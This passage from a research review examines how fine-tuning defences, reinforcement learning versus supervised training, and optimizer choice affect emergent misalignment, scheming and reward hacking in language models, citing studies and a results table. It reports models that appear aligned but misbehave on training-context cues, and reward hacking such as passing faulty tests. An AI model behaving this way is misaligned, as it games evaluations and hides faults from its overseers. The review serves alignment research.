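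Random helpful answers worked fairly well, but selected ones worked better. To select them, the researchers scored each answer by how much less likely it was under models they had deliberately misaligned than under the original model. They then removed refusals, which would otherwise have dominated the selection and made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The first two columns are averages over four sets of bad training data. The third shows whether a defence prevents a model from learning something unusual but harmless, in this case arithmetic in which the operation symbols have swapped meanings.

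| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain | Accuracy with swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| Penalty on output change | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on activation change | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Malicious instruction | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Random helpful data (5%) | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
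| Selected helpful data (5%) | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

Adding 5% of well-chosen data removed nearly all the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact. The output penalty also prevented most broad misalignment, but it stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable. The two studies also used different models and scores, but changing what the data reward still had a far greater effect than switching among the 29 learning-rate schedules.

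Two later papers give reasons to be cautious about such defences. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a defence that restricts certain internal features worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further training. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models can appear aligned after some common interventions yet behave badly again when a question contains cues from the original training context. A low misalignment score on general questions may therefore show only that the bad behaviour has become harder to trigger.

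### Whether reinforcement learning stays nearer the starting model

Arguments about scheming mostly concern reinforcement learning, which differs from supervised fine-tuning in more than its optimizer settings. In reinforcement learning, the model usually trains on-policy, on answers it has just produced itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this biases training towards the ways of doing a new task well that are closest to the original model's behaviour.

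Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one form 40% of the time, correctly in another form 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong answers and keep the two correct forms in the same proportion, at 80% and 20%. Supervised training on examples that all use the second form might push the model to use it every time. Both resulting policies are always correct, but their KL divergences from the original behaviour are 1 bit and 3.3 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the accurate policy with the smallest divergence. The proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent, which is not generally true of neural networks.

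The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using dozens of settings for each to find its best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping other abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with little loss of other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning lost much more for the same improvement. The KL divergence on the new task predicted the amount of forgetting very well in a small image task (R² = 0.96) and moderately well in the language models (R² = 0.71). Changes in the weights predicted it much less well.

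To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the science questions. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Only the source of the answers made a clear difference. In the image task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning protects against forgetting only by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data, and found that supervised training caused little forgetting if the model regularly generated fresh answers to train on.

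Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, challenge this explanation. They trained small student models to imitate larger teacher models, separately varying the learning rate and whether the answers came from the student or the teacher. Average performance on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. The source of the answers mattered much less. With one version of the imitation loss, accuracy on the new tasks was 71–73% in every condition, so the higher rate caused more forgetting without any gain in skill.

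This is strong evidence that the learning rate matters, which agrees with Rofin and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor*. In imitation, the teacher specifies how likely every next word should be, so the student has much less freedom to choose among equally good solutions. A reward for correct answers leaves that choice open, and the bias Shenfeld and colleagues describe influences it.

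If reinforcement learning does stay near the original model, pretraining should have more influence on the final motives, as Mallen and Shlegeris allow in their behavioural selection model. That would be reassuring if the pretrained habits are good. But the KL divergence compares outputs on the training task. An aligned model and a schemer that give identical answers there have the same divergence from the original model, so a bias towards small divergence favours neither. Carlsmith's "nearest" goal depends on how training changes the model internally, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that models with similar outputs do not always have similar weights.

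### Reward hacking and deception

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reward hacking, deception or the goals of a reinforcement learning agent differ between SGD, Adam and Muon, or across a range of batch sizes. Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend, such as passing faulty tests. It usually makes sense to keep the optimizer fixed in studies of reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, used the same learning rate and 200 training steps for every method, so that differences in hacking would come from the defences it compared.

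The closest work, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), tracked the main directions in which training changed the weights. A run that learned to hack its reward drifted further from the directions of normal learning than a clean run did, and the paper proposes reducing hacking by keeping updates aligned with trusted directions. Muon and Adam also change the direction of updates, so they could conceivably make hacking more or less likely. But the drift could equally be a consequence of learning to hack, in which case a model trained with a different optimizer might learn the same behaviour through different weight changes.

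There is even less evidence on honesty. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting partly with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but they combined it with five tests of other abilities. A model can also fail TruthfulQA out of ignorance rather than dishonesty.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on goals with fairly little compute in the coin game or the mazes. They could train agents with several optimizers and learning rates until the agents earned equal reward, then move the coin. They would need many seeds, since the seed alone can change an agent's preferences. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of agents with the wrong goal would take roughly 400 runs per setting, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have already trained more than 1,000 agents in a single study.
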